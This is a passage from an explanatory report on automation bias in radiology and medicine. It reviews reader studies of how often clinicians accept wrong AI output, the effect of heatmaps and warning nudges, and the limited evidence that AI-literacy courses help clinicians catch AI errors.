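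| Invented finding or wrong side in a draft | The image does not match the sentence | Radiologists repeatedly delete or reverse similar statements | Correct the draft and save the original |
| Omitted finding in a draft | None in the text | Radiologists add the same kinds of finding, or later scans reveal them | Read the images before the draft |
| Hidden doubt in a draft | Firm wording about a borderline image | Final reports are more cautious than drafts | Rewrite the conclusion from the images |

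## How often clinicians follow wrong AI output

Researchers measure how often radiologists accept wrong AI output by running *reader studies*, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under controlled conditions. The researchers either invent wrong outputs or pick cases that a real tool got wrong, then score the readers against the reference standard.

Much of this work uses mammograms, which radiologists grade on a scale called BI-RADS. Category 1 means normal, 2 means benign, 3 means probably benign but due for repeat imaging in a few months, and 4 and 5 mean suspicious enough for a biopsy.

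### The mammography experiments

The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In this study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

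| Readers | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers probably reflects both the harm from incorrect suggestions and the help from correct ones, which would have prevented some wrong grades. Every mammogram carried a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have graded the same images unaided.

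In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, the readers read them again with marks from Lunit's commercial software. The researchers had deliberately included 28 examinations that the software got wrong: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 normal examinations it had marked. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six.

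On the 14 false alarms, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI. If they had simply followed the marks, it should have fallen. One possible reason is that low scores reassured them, since the software marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with two marks scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when reading alone, and two did so with AI. Another possible reason is that the readers became less willing to recall anybody in the second round, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity. If so, they should also have recalled fewer of the cancers that the AI marked correctly.

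A group led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested how radiologists respond to slightly wrong AI output. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. In 30% of cases, the researchers secretly shifted the AI's category by one step. When readers saw the AI's category before deciding, they followed the shifted one in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%), which the researchers counted as automation bias. When they saw it only after a first reading, they wrongly revised their answer towards it in 61 of 180 (33.9%), which the researchers called *anchoring-related revision bias*.

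Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast cases. The residents read descriptions of the findings, without images, alongside an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a wrong estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Among the ten early-stage residents, the share who chose the right next step (such as a biopsy) fell from 77.3% with sound estimates to 45.3% with wrong ones, and from 92% to 48% when the case was a cancer. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, scored 90.7% with sound estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

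### Three causes of the same wrong answer

All these figures count readers who ended up wrong when the AI was wrong. They could have got there in three ways, and each needs different training:

- *Inability*: the reader could not have interpreted the image correctly alone. The remedy is more teaching in image interpretation, and a warning about AI won't help.
- *Reduced search*: the reader could have found the abnormality but looked less thoroughly because of the AI output. The remedy is practice at searching whole scans, including many that the AI has left unmarked.
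- *Deference*: the reader saw the finding, judged it correctly and then gave way to the AI. The remedy is practice at deciding when to hold a view against the tool and when to drop it.

The design of a study determines which of these it can detect.

| Design | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Every case comes with an AI output | Whether readers do worse when the AI is wrong, but not why |
| The same readers also read the same cases unaided | How many of the errors they would have made anyway |
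| The reader answers, sees the AI output and answers again | How often a reader abandons a correct answer |
| Eye tracking during aided and unaided readings | Whether the reader looked at the abnormality |
| The reader records the finding, its category and the next step separately | At which step the reader gave way |

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, analysed five radiologists who decided whether each of 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT. A fake AI gave wrong results on 12 of the X-rays. In the condition with the most errors, the radiologists missed 33.0% of the cancers that the AI had called normal, compared with 2.7% when they read the same X-rays unaided. They asked for a needless CT on 86.0% of the normal X-rays that the AI had called abnormal, compared with 51.4% unaided. The wrong output therefore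 added similar amounts to both kinds of error, about 30 percentage points to the misses and 35 to the needless scans. The needless scans were much more common overall because the radiologists already asked for many of them unaided.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the AI's in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the pathologist had changed from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12.

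The pathologists switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in 12 of 120 readings (10%), but that rate understates deference because the 120 include readings they had already got wrong alone. They can have been right unaided in at most 39 readings, made up of the 12 switches and the 27 readings outside the 93 matches. They therefore switched in at least 31% of the readings they had got right alone (12 of 39). That is close to the rate in Milan, though it rests on few readings. Some of the switches might also have happened without AI, since people change their minds between sittings.

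Deference is clearest when the reader commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. Readers did this in the Milan readings with AI shown second, so reduced search can't explain the 33.9%. The residents' study isolates deference in another way. The findings were already written out, so residents had nothing to search for, and they gave a category and a next step separately. When the AI was wrong, residents still chose the right category in 93 of 150 readings, but in 19.4% of those 93 they changed the next step to follow the AI. Teaching them to grade lesions better would not have prevented these errors.

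Asking readers why they changed their minds takes less work than either design. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, residents who changed a category after seeing AI output gave mixed reasons, including a finding they had overlooked and the AI had highlighted, and greater trust in the AI than in themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the reason in 83.4% of cases. Self-reports cannot show when readers searched less, though, because a reader who has skipped part of an image doesn't know what was there.

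Eye tracking can help show why a reader missed a cancer. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* lists useful measures, such as the time before the reader first looks at the target, the time spent looking at it and the length of the path the eyes take. If the reader never looks at the cancer, the search failed. If the reader looks at it for some time but reports nothing, they either could not recognize it or deferred to the AI, and an unaided reading can help to tell which.

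Taib and colleagues found that readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second on the cancers that AI had missed, compared with 0.47 when reading unaided. The researchers attribute the undetected lesions to reduced search effort, in comments quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference amounts to less than one fixation over 25 seconds, the median reading time AuntMinnie gives for cases without marks. It could explain why sensitivity fell by nearly half only if readers withdrew their attention mainly from the part of the breast with the cancer, and a rate per second doesn't measure where they looked. The researchers also recorded slightly shorter fixations, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These were on the false alarms, according to their abstract, although AuntMinnie reports them for the missed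 cancers.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* is a Dutch-led eye-tracking study of radiologists reading mammograms, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues. With AI, the radiologists spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This saves effort when the AI flags the right place, but it takes time away from a cancer that the AI has missed while flagging a harmless spot elsewhere.

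Pesapane's group suggests that radiologists read the images before opening the AI output, yet its own readers followed wrong categories almost as often when they had read first. By contrast, *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites several experiments with detection marks in which over-reliance was worse when the marks were visible from the start. The distinction between search and deference may explain this difference. Reading first plausibly protects the search, because the reader has covered the whole image before seeing any marks. It does much less to help a reader stand by a judgement that the AI then contradicts, so a department that introduces the rule should still expect radiologists to defer to wrong output.

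### Experience

Experienced readers usually resist wrong AI output better. In Milan, when the AI output was shown first, the two least experienced radiologists followed wrong categories in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%), and the two most experienced in 18 of 60 (30.0%). With only two radiologists in each group, individual differences could account for the whole gap.

The contrast between inexperienced and very experienced readers was sharper in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries), and the AI wrongly marked harmless variations in the vessels on some scans. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without AI.

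In other studies, however, experienced or skilled readers lost sensitivity. Taib and colleagues' readers were veterans, and their sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of marking software. CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points in the readers who were worst at telling cancer from normal tissue and lowered it by 14.5 points in the six who were best.

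Whether the AI adds a false mark or misses a finding may explain much of this. An expert can usually recognise the harmless structure behind a false mark, but that knowledge doesn't help them find an unmarked cancer if they have stopped searching. The aneurysm study counted false marks, and its most experienced readers were unaffected by them. The experienced readers in the British study coped well with false marks but badly with cancers the AI had missed. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna points out this contrast in an editorial quoted by Hall. The advanced residents were given the findings explicitly, and wrong estimates hardly affected them.

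This is an inference from studies with different tasks, and the size of the AI's error also matters. An estimate that is off by 40 points is easier to reject than a category shifted by one step, which may be why the senior radiologists in Milan did worse than the senior residents. If the inference is right, senior radiologists need training mostly on scans where the AI has missed something. Juniors need those scans too, along with scans the AI has falsely marked and practice at disagreeing with it.

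### Heatmaps and other explanations

Many tools display an explanation with their output, often a colour map called a *heatmap*. In theory, a reader can check the coloured region and reject the result if nothing there justifies it. The Milan study supports this, as the rate of automation bias fell from 36.1% to 17.8% with heatmaps, and the rate of anchoring-related revision fell from 33.9% to 17.2%. The least experienced readers improved most, with their rate of automation bias falling from 41.7% to 20.0%.

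RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a larger experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw a *local* explanation (a box around the suspicious area), and others saw a *global* one (similar images from earlier patients). When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, accuracy was little different between the two groups, at 23.6% and 26.1%. Physicians with local explanations made up their minds about the advice faster, whether or not it was correct.

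The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different things. The Milan study compared heatmaps with no explanation. The chest X-ray study compared boxes with another kind of explanation, so it can't show whether a box is worse than no explanation. Its finding about wrong advice is also about how quickly physicians agreed, and those shown boxes did not make clearly more errors.

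The wrong advice also differed. A simulated assistant can place a box where it supports the wrong diagnosis. In Milan, the researchers changed the category that a real model had produced. If they left its heatmap unchanged, the heatmap still reflected the model's original answer, and readers could have noticed the mismatch. Real errors don't create this mismatch, because the same model produces both the error and the heatmap. The heatmap session also seems to have come last for all readers, after they had seen the same mammograms twice.

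Heatmaps may not stop radiologists from following wrong AI suggestions. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists graded 15 mammograms, with wrong suggestions for 8 of the 30 breasts. Some saw only the suggestion, some also saw a heatmap, and some saw a heatmap and numerical details of the case. All the groups tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps to show the area most likely to be abnormal, so they imitated a real tool's output imperfectly.

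In the second part of the same experiment, the researchers first showed some radiologists a video on the pitfalls of AI. The video did not overcome the influence of wrong suggestions either. One video is a weak test of teaching, and trials in physicians who had taken a full AI course are more informative.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned radiologists to see either a real algorithm's score alone or the score with the algorithm's heatmap while looking for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. The heatmap group did 4.7 percentage points better. This figure pools right and wrong AI output, and only seven of the images showed a lesion, so it is weak evidence of whether heatmaps help radiologists resist AI errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, by contrast, participants'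 accuracy generally fell when they saw a heatmap and recovered when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

Heatmaps can also highlight the wrong part of the image. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Grad-CAM, the method behind the Milan heatmaps, scored 0.41 for pointing at the lesion, where 1 means every time. None of the 14 studies in the review had tested the effect on readers. Pesapane has since warned trainees, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, that a heatmap indicates "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

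The form of an AI explanation affects which errors it can reveal. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied software that judges how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let readers check individual lesions and catch local errors, but it didn't let them check how the software had combined the lesions into a stage. Trainers should therefore find out which errors their department's display can reveal, and include training cases with errors that it cannot.

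### Keeping the AI result on record

Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether radiologists follow AI more when its result is kept on file. In one session they told the radiologists that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. The AI results shown were the same in both sessions. A further session kept the result on file and added a box around any region the AI marked as abnormal.

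| Condition | Missed cancers when the AI said "normal" | Needless CTs when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists followed wrong results somewhat more often when they believed the record would be kept. The difference was statistically significant for needless CTs but not for missed cancers. Each percentage for missed cancers comes from only 20 decisions (five radiologists reading four X-rays each), so a six-point gap is about one decision. The researchers suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when someone could later find a disagreement on file. This is plausible, and the effect might be stronger in real practice, since nobody in the experiment could be sued.

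The box result also calls for caution. The AI drew no box on the cancers it missed, so a box can't have pointed the radiologists to them. Bernstein and colleagues think boxes on other X-rays may have saved the radiologists effort that they could then spend on the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the result.

Deleting AI results as a precaution would hamper local audits, which depend on them. Storing the results in a separate audit database, outside the patient's file, might avoid this conflict, but Bernstein and colleagues did not test that option.

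### How far the figures apply to practice

Most of these experiments used far more wrong output than a working tool produces. The AI was wrong on 13% of the X-rays in Bernstein and colleagues' study, 30% of the mammograms in the Milan study, 47% of those in the British study and half of the residents' cases. Researchers add errors because, at the pathology trial's 2.3% error rate, they would need about 520 cases to collect a dozen.

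It isn't clear which way this distorts the results. Frequent errors may make readers more watchful. The residents rated their confidence in the AI at a median of 4 out of 5 when its estimate was sound and 2 when it was wrong, so many had noticed a problem. After months of correct output, a radiologist may be less watchful than readers in an experiment, and Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists might then overlook a change in performance after a software update. On the other hand, the readers in these experiments knew that their mistakes would not harm patients, and they may have taken less care than they would at work.

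Disease was also far more common in these studies than in routine screening. Two-thirds of the mammograms in the British study showed cancer, as did half of those in Milan, whereas the London screening services that tried Google's system found cancer in fewer than 1% of examinations. Readers who expect disease recall more people, which changes the rates of both kinds of error. Pesapane's group accepts that its results show the direction of the bias and whether it can be reduced, but not how often it occurs in screening.

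The small number of readers is a separate problem that more images don't solve. Having six radiologists read 200 mammograms can show precisely how those six perform, but it gives only a rough estimate for radiologists in general. The evidence also covers a narrow range of work. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no comparable experiment has exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. There is similarly little evidence on radiologists who edit AI-drafted reports.

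The harm must also be weighed against the errors that AI prevents. In the pathology trial, 477 readings went from wrong to right with AI and 32 became less accurate. As a rough illustration for radiology, the tool at the invented Hospital A misses five patients per 1,000 scans. If radiologists' sensitivity on those five fell by 32 percentage points, as it did in the British study, they would overlook one or two more patients per 1,000 scans than they would without AI.

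## What AI-literacy courses teach and what they change

Most training for clinicians who work with AI aims to build AI literacy, which EU law requires hospitals to support. It is much less certain whether these courses help radiologists resist automation bias. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists teaching against automation bias as an approach that educators have proposed but not yet tested in a randomised trial.

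### A typical course

Woods, Lyons and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of these courses in *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers*. They found 27 courses with evaluations published by August 2024, covering about 2,160 learners. Most taught doctors or medical students, and about a quarter included radiologists. Of these courses, 44% lasted less than a week and 11% lasted more than six months. About 30% consisted of a single session.

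| Topic | Share of courses |
|---|---|
| Introduction to AI | 67% |
| Limitations and risks | 48% |
| Ethics and law | 44% |
| Safe clinical use and critical appraisal | 33% |
| AI theory | 30% |
| Building a model with code | 22% |
| Reviewing existing AI tools | 7% |

Six courses taught people to build a model, and two had them review tools already on the market. Radiologists are far more likely to need to review a tool than to build one.

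A Dutch programme for radiologists, described by Li and colleagues, combined lectures, laboratory sessions and discussions with experts over three days. Another course, included in the review by Woods and colleagues, gave two half-hour lectures a day over Zoom for a week, to an average of 75 people. Many radiologists have had no formal AI training. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 155 Turkish radiology residents in which 84.5% had received none, and another of 136 imaging professionals across 25 countries in which 10.3% had received some. In the UK, *Radiology AI training and assessment* reports that structured teaching for trainees varies by region and that few radiologists have enough experience of AI to teach it.

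Schuur, Rezazade Mehrizi and Ranschaert (2021), in *Training opportunities of artificial intelligence (AI) in radiology*, analysed 100 programmes offered to radiologists in 2019 and the first half of 2020. Short, stand-alone sessions made up 80% of them, and around 60% lasted less than an hour. About 85% concentrated on basic concepts, which learners mostly took in by listening. The few programmes with practical work tended to teach coding, and very few let radiologists do their usual work with a real AI product. These programmes were shorter than the courses reviewed by Woods and colleagues, but that doesn't prove that courses have grown longer, because Schuur and colleagues counted advertised programmes, while Woods and colleagues counted courses with published evaluations.

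### What the evaluations measure

Woods and colleagues sorted the evaluations using the Kirkpatrick–Barr model, a standard scale for training programmes that runs from whether learners liked the course to whether patients benefited. They could place a course at several levels.

| What the evaluation measured | Courses (of 27) |
|---|---|
| Learners' reactions, such as satisfaction | 19 |
| Attitudes, including confidence | 21 |
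| Knowledge or skills | 6 |
| Behaviour at work | 2 |
| Changes in the organisation or benefits to patients | 0 |

Six courses measured knowledge or skills, but only three of them tested performance. In one of these three, radiology residents learned to program and train a model of their own. Learners from the two courses credited with changing behaviour reportedly went on to AI research, workplace projects, internships or PhDs. The reviewers grouped all the reported benefits into 15 categories, none of which was detecting wrong AI output. None of the 27 evaluations was a randomised trial.

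The evidence from radiology is no stronger. Li and colleagues note that most outcomes are self-rated confidence or satisfaction. After the Dutch programme, residents rated their own knowledge of AI more highly and 75% said the content applied to their work, but nobody tested that knowledge. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology* (Morales-Cevallos, Ma Lam and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 publications, including three evaluations of AI courses for radiology residents, all of which relied on the residents' own ratings.

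The same review reports positive or improved educational outcomes in about 86% of its publications. The publications counted as positive include opinion pieces, proposed curricula and a survey of Nordic radiographers' attitudes, so the figure is not the share of courses that worked. Of the seven publications that the review's table lists under "performance", six tested AI systems, for example by giving ChatGPT an examination, and the seventh proposed a curriculum.

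Reviews also tend to mix teaching *about* AI with teaching *with* AI, which has better evidence. In one trial that Li and colleagues describe, residents who learned breast ultrasound with the help of detection software scored 52 out of 100, compared with 38 for those who studied alone. The trial had only 12 residents in three groups. Its result suggests that software can help people learn to read images, but does not show whether they can tell when the software is wrong.

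Longer courses also lose participants. Of 93 people who took a 12-week online course in Germany, 28 finished it. A lecture series for American residents began with 12 learners and had five at the last lecture. Those who stay are probably the most motivated, so a survey at the end makes the course look better than it is. Longer courses aren't necessarily better evaluated, either. *Teaching Model Context Protocol, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and AI Agents* describes a 56-hour programme for hospital staff, which the organisers evaluated with surveys before and after but no comparison group.

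### Wrong advice after 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a test of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025 by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The training was much longer than the sessions that were most common in 2020, which lasted under an hour.

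Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions (*vignettes*). They could use their usual reference sources and, if they wished, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each patient. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. According to the registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and doctors with this training should have been able to identify them.

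*Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the main outcome, a score for diagnostic reasoning. For each patient, physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and up to three next steps. They earned points for each part. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which recommendations the physician had seen.

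| Outcome | Correct advice on all six cases | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Even the smallest loss in that range, about 8 points, is substantial.

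These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the loss on those cases was about 28 points, twice the average. Under the same assumption, the unadjusted figures imply that physicians still reached the correct top diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. These correct diagnoses should not all be credited to good judgement, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest never saw its advice.

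### What the comparison can show

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of AI-literacy training. It does not measure the training's effect, because every participant was trained. Measuring that would have required two additional groups, both untrained.

| | Correct advice on all six cases | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Trained physicians | 84.9% | 73.3% |
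| Untrained physicians | Not tested | Not tested |

The effect of the course on resistance to errors would then be:

effect of course = (fall in score among untrained physicians) − (fall in score among trained physicians)

The published result could mean that the course helped, did nothing or did harm, depending on how many points untrained physicians would have lost. If they would have lost 30, the course halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost 5, it made matters worse, perhaps by encouraging people to trust the chatbot. The trial is therefore not evidence that AI-literacy training fails or that more training is the answer.

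A comparison group can be simple to arrange. One two-day digital health course that Woods and colleagues reviewed had 33 participants and used 29 people on its waiting list as controls. The closest equivalent in radiology is the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, in which only some of the radiologists saw a warning video.

The Lahore trial also had no group working without a chatbot, so the 14 points may partly reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. A physician who recognised an error and ignored the recommendation would still have done worse than a colleague who received a good one. An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests how large this effect might be. In that trial, 60 trained physicians, of whom 58 finished, worked through up to six vignettes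 using conventional resources, with or without a chatbot. Those with the chatbot scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points.

If physicians lost a 27.5-point benefit on half the cases, their average would fall by about 14 points, which is the drop the later trial found. The match is partly luck, since the two trials tested different groups of physicians under different conditions. But the 14-point drop could come mostly from lost help and only a little from physicians being misled. The Dratsch mammography experiment had the same weakness, because every image came with a suggestion.

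There is better evidence of active harm in students. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) discuss a trial by Teng and colleagues in which 111 preclinical medical students answered 25 multiple-choice questions. One group had no AI, one had reliable explanations from a language model, and one had explanations that sounded authoritative but were wrong. The wrong explanations lowered accuracy compared with no AI, and the reliable ones did not raise it. The misled students also tended to be confident whether or not their answers were right. An experienced physician, however, has more knowledge with which to contradict a bad explanation.

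Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in a 2026 reply in *NEJM AI*, which also published the Lahore trial. They argue that wrong information from any source would have this effect. A mistaken referral letter or a senior colleague's bad advice can also send a doctor towards the wrong diagnosis, and the trial did not compare the chatbot with either. Researchers could test whether physicians defer to AI in particular by giving another group the same wrong text and attributing it to a colleague.

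The objection doesn't make the lower scores less worrying for patients, but it matters for course design. Teaching people how machines fail makes sense if they follow a chatbot because they think machines are reliable. But if they follow any plausible claim that arrives before they have finished thinking, lessons on how language models work address the wrong cause, and practice at checking claims against the evidence would help more. The Lahore trial doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

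For radiology, the trial's largest limitation is that its cases were text. It can measure deference to the AI and gaps in medical knowledge, but not whether radiologists search images less thoroughly when they use AI, because a written case has no close equivalent to an abnormal scan on which the tool has marked nothing. Errors were also unrealistically frequent, as in the reader studies.

### Trained physicians also waste good advice

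In the first Lahore trial, the chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who were using it. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or set aside good answers. Either way, the training had not brought them to *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Together, the two trials suggest that physicians trained to use AI can both accept wrong output and reject correct output.

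The researchers interpret the 27.5-point gain as evidence that AI education is needed, and an earlier American trial seems at first to support them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited physicians by specialty and randomly assigned some of them to use a chatbot. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had a median score of 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

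Without an untrained group in Lahore, the trial can't show how much of the Pakistani physicians' 27.5-point gain came from the course. Untrained American physicians gained only 2 points, but they scored 74% with conventional resources, compared with 42.6% for the Pakistani physicians, who therefore had much more room to improve. The trials also took place in different countries at different times. Any of these differences could explain the larger gain.

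### Adding a warning to the advice

If training leaves people vulnerable to AI errors, a hospital might change what they see when they make a decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A *nudge* changes how a choice is presented to steer people without restricting them. The 72 physicians in this trial were also AI-trained; entry required at least ten hours of instruction on chatbots, according to Clinical Trials Finder. They assessed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations in both groups contained deliberate errors.

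One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, so that physicians would start with realistic expectations. The second rated the accuracy of the recommendation for each case, using a number and a red, amber or green traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

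The nudge probably helps trained physicians, but the true benefit could be anywhere from trivial to large. Comparing 7.6 with the earlier 14.0 does not reliably show that the nudge undoes half the harm, because the second trial used a newer chatbot and different physicians. The trial also cannot separate the effects of the two cues. The general accuracy figure is very easy to display, while the traffic light requires three more models to check every answer. Some of the gain may have come from physicians accepting good advice more readily when the light was favourable, which is useful but is not the same skill as catching errors.

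The traffic light works only if the checking models detect the error. Here the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's text, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. A real error may come from a gap that several models share, in which case the light would mark it as reliable. In radiology, the equivalent would be to run a second detection tool and warn the reader when the two disagree. This might work, since the three haemorrhage tools compared earlier often made different errors. But each tool also adds false alarms, and participants in the Lahore trial did not have to read images.

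The nudge trial also suggests how large a trial of a course would have to be. It had 72 physicians, and its confidence interval was about 12 points wide. A trial of the same size and precision comparing trained with untrained physicians would have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the course raised scores by at least about nine points. A smaller trial that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence that the course was useless.

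### A lecture followed by practice

A newer kind of exercise combines a lecture with practice. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students, who had not yet started hospital placements, an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then worked on a diagnostic case in a web application, where they ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again, and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

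After students used the chatbot, the accuracy of their rankings rose for 65, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94, and the average improved. The students who did worst at first improved most, but some of that would happen in any repeated test, because they had the most room to improve and some had probably been unlucky the first time. Some students might also have changed their rankings if they had simply reconsidered them without the AI.

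Students whose answers improved and students whose answers got worse both rated the AI as more influential than students whose answers stayed the same did. They noticed that the AI had influenced them but did not seem to notice whether it had helped. Asking students how much the AI affected them therefore won't show a teacher who was misled. The teacher needs to compare their answers from before and after with the correct diagnosis. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such practice with a discussion led by teaching staff, who can show students where they went wrong.

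As in Lahore, everyone received the teaching, so the exercise can't show whether the lecture on AI's limitations reduced the number who were misled. Even with the lecture shortly beforehand, one student in seven had a worse answer after consulting the chatbot.

Longer supervised practice might do more, but the evidence is indirect. Ong and colleagues also describe a study by Xin and colleagues, who followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of hospital placements where they used AI under the supervision of experienced clinicians. Students who engaged more with AI later reported higher AI literacy, and higher AI literacy was associated with higher critical thinking scores. Students rated themselves on all three measures, and those who like AI may also rate their own AI literacy highly.

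### What to expect from a general course

A general course can teach useful vocabulary. A radiologist who knows what a decision threshold is can understand why a tool raises so many false alarms, and one who has heard of distribution shift has a reason to mention the new scanner when the tool starts giving odd results. A few of the evaluations that Woods and colleagues reviewed tested knowledge and found that it improved.

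A course can also teach staff to look up a tool's intended use, which makes them less likely to treat a chest X-ray that the AI left unmarked as evidence that the ribs are intact. It can teach them whom to alert when an output looks wrong, what details to record and how to report a scan that the AI never processed. No trial has measured these benefits, but they depend mainly on having the information, which a course can supply. Much of that information is local, such as which version of a haemorrhage tool a hospital runs and whom to call when it fails. A national online course cannot cover this, so the department has to add an hour or so of its own teaching.

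The abilities that protect a patient from a particular wrong output are another matter. The published evaluations do not show that a general AI-literacy course enables radiologists to:

- find an abnormality that the AI has left unmarked;
- keep to a correct reading when the AI contradicts it;
- accept correct output while rejecting wrong output, instead of becoming more suspicious of everything;
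- recognise that a model is failing on one group of local patients;
- do any of these things six months later on a busy shift.

An AI-literacy course might teach some of the skills radiologists need to detect AI errors. But a department has no good reason to assume it does until someone compares radiologists who have and haven't taken the course, using images that include AI errors. Exercises built from a tool's known failures at least give radiologists practice in detecting them.

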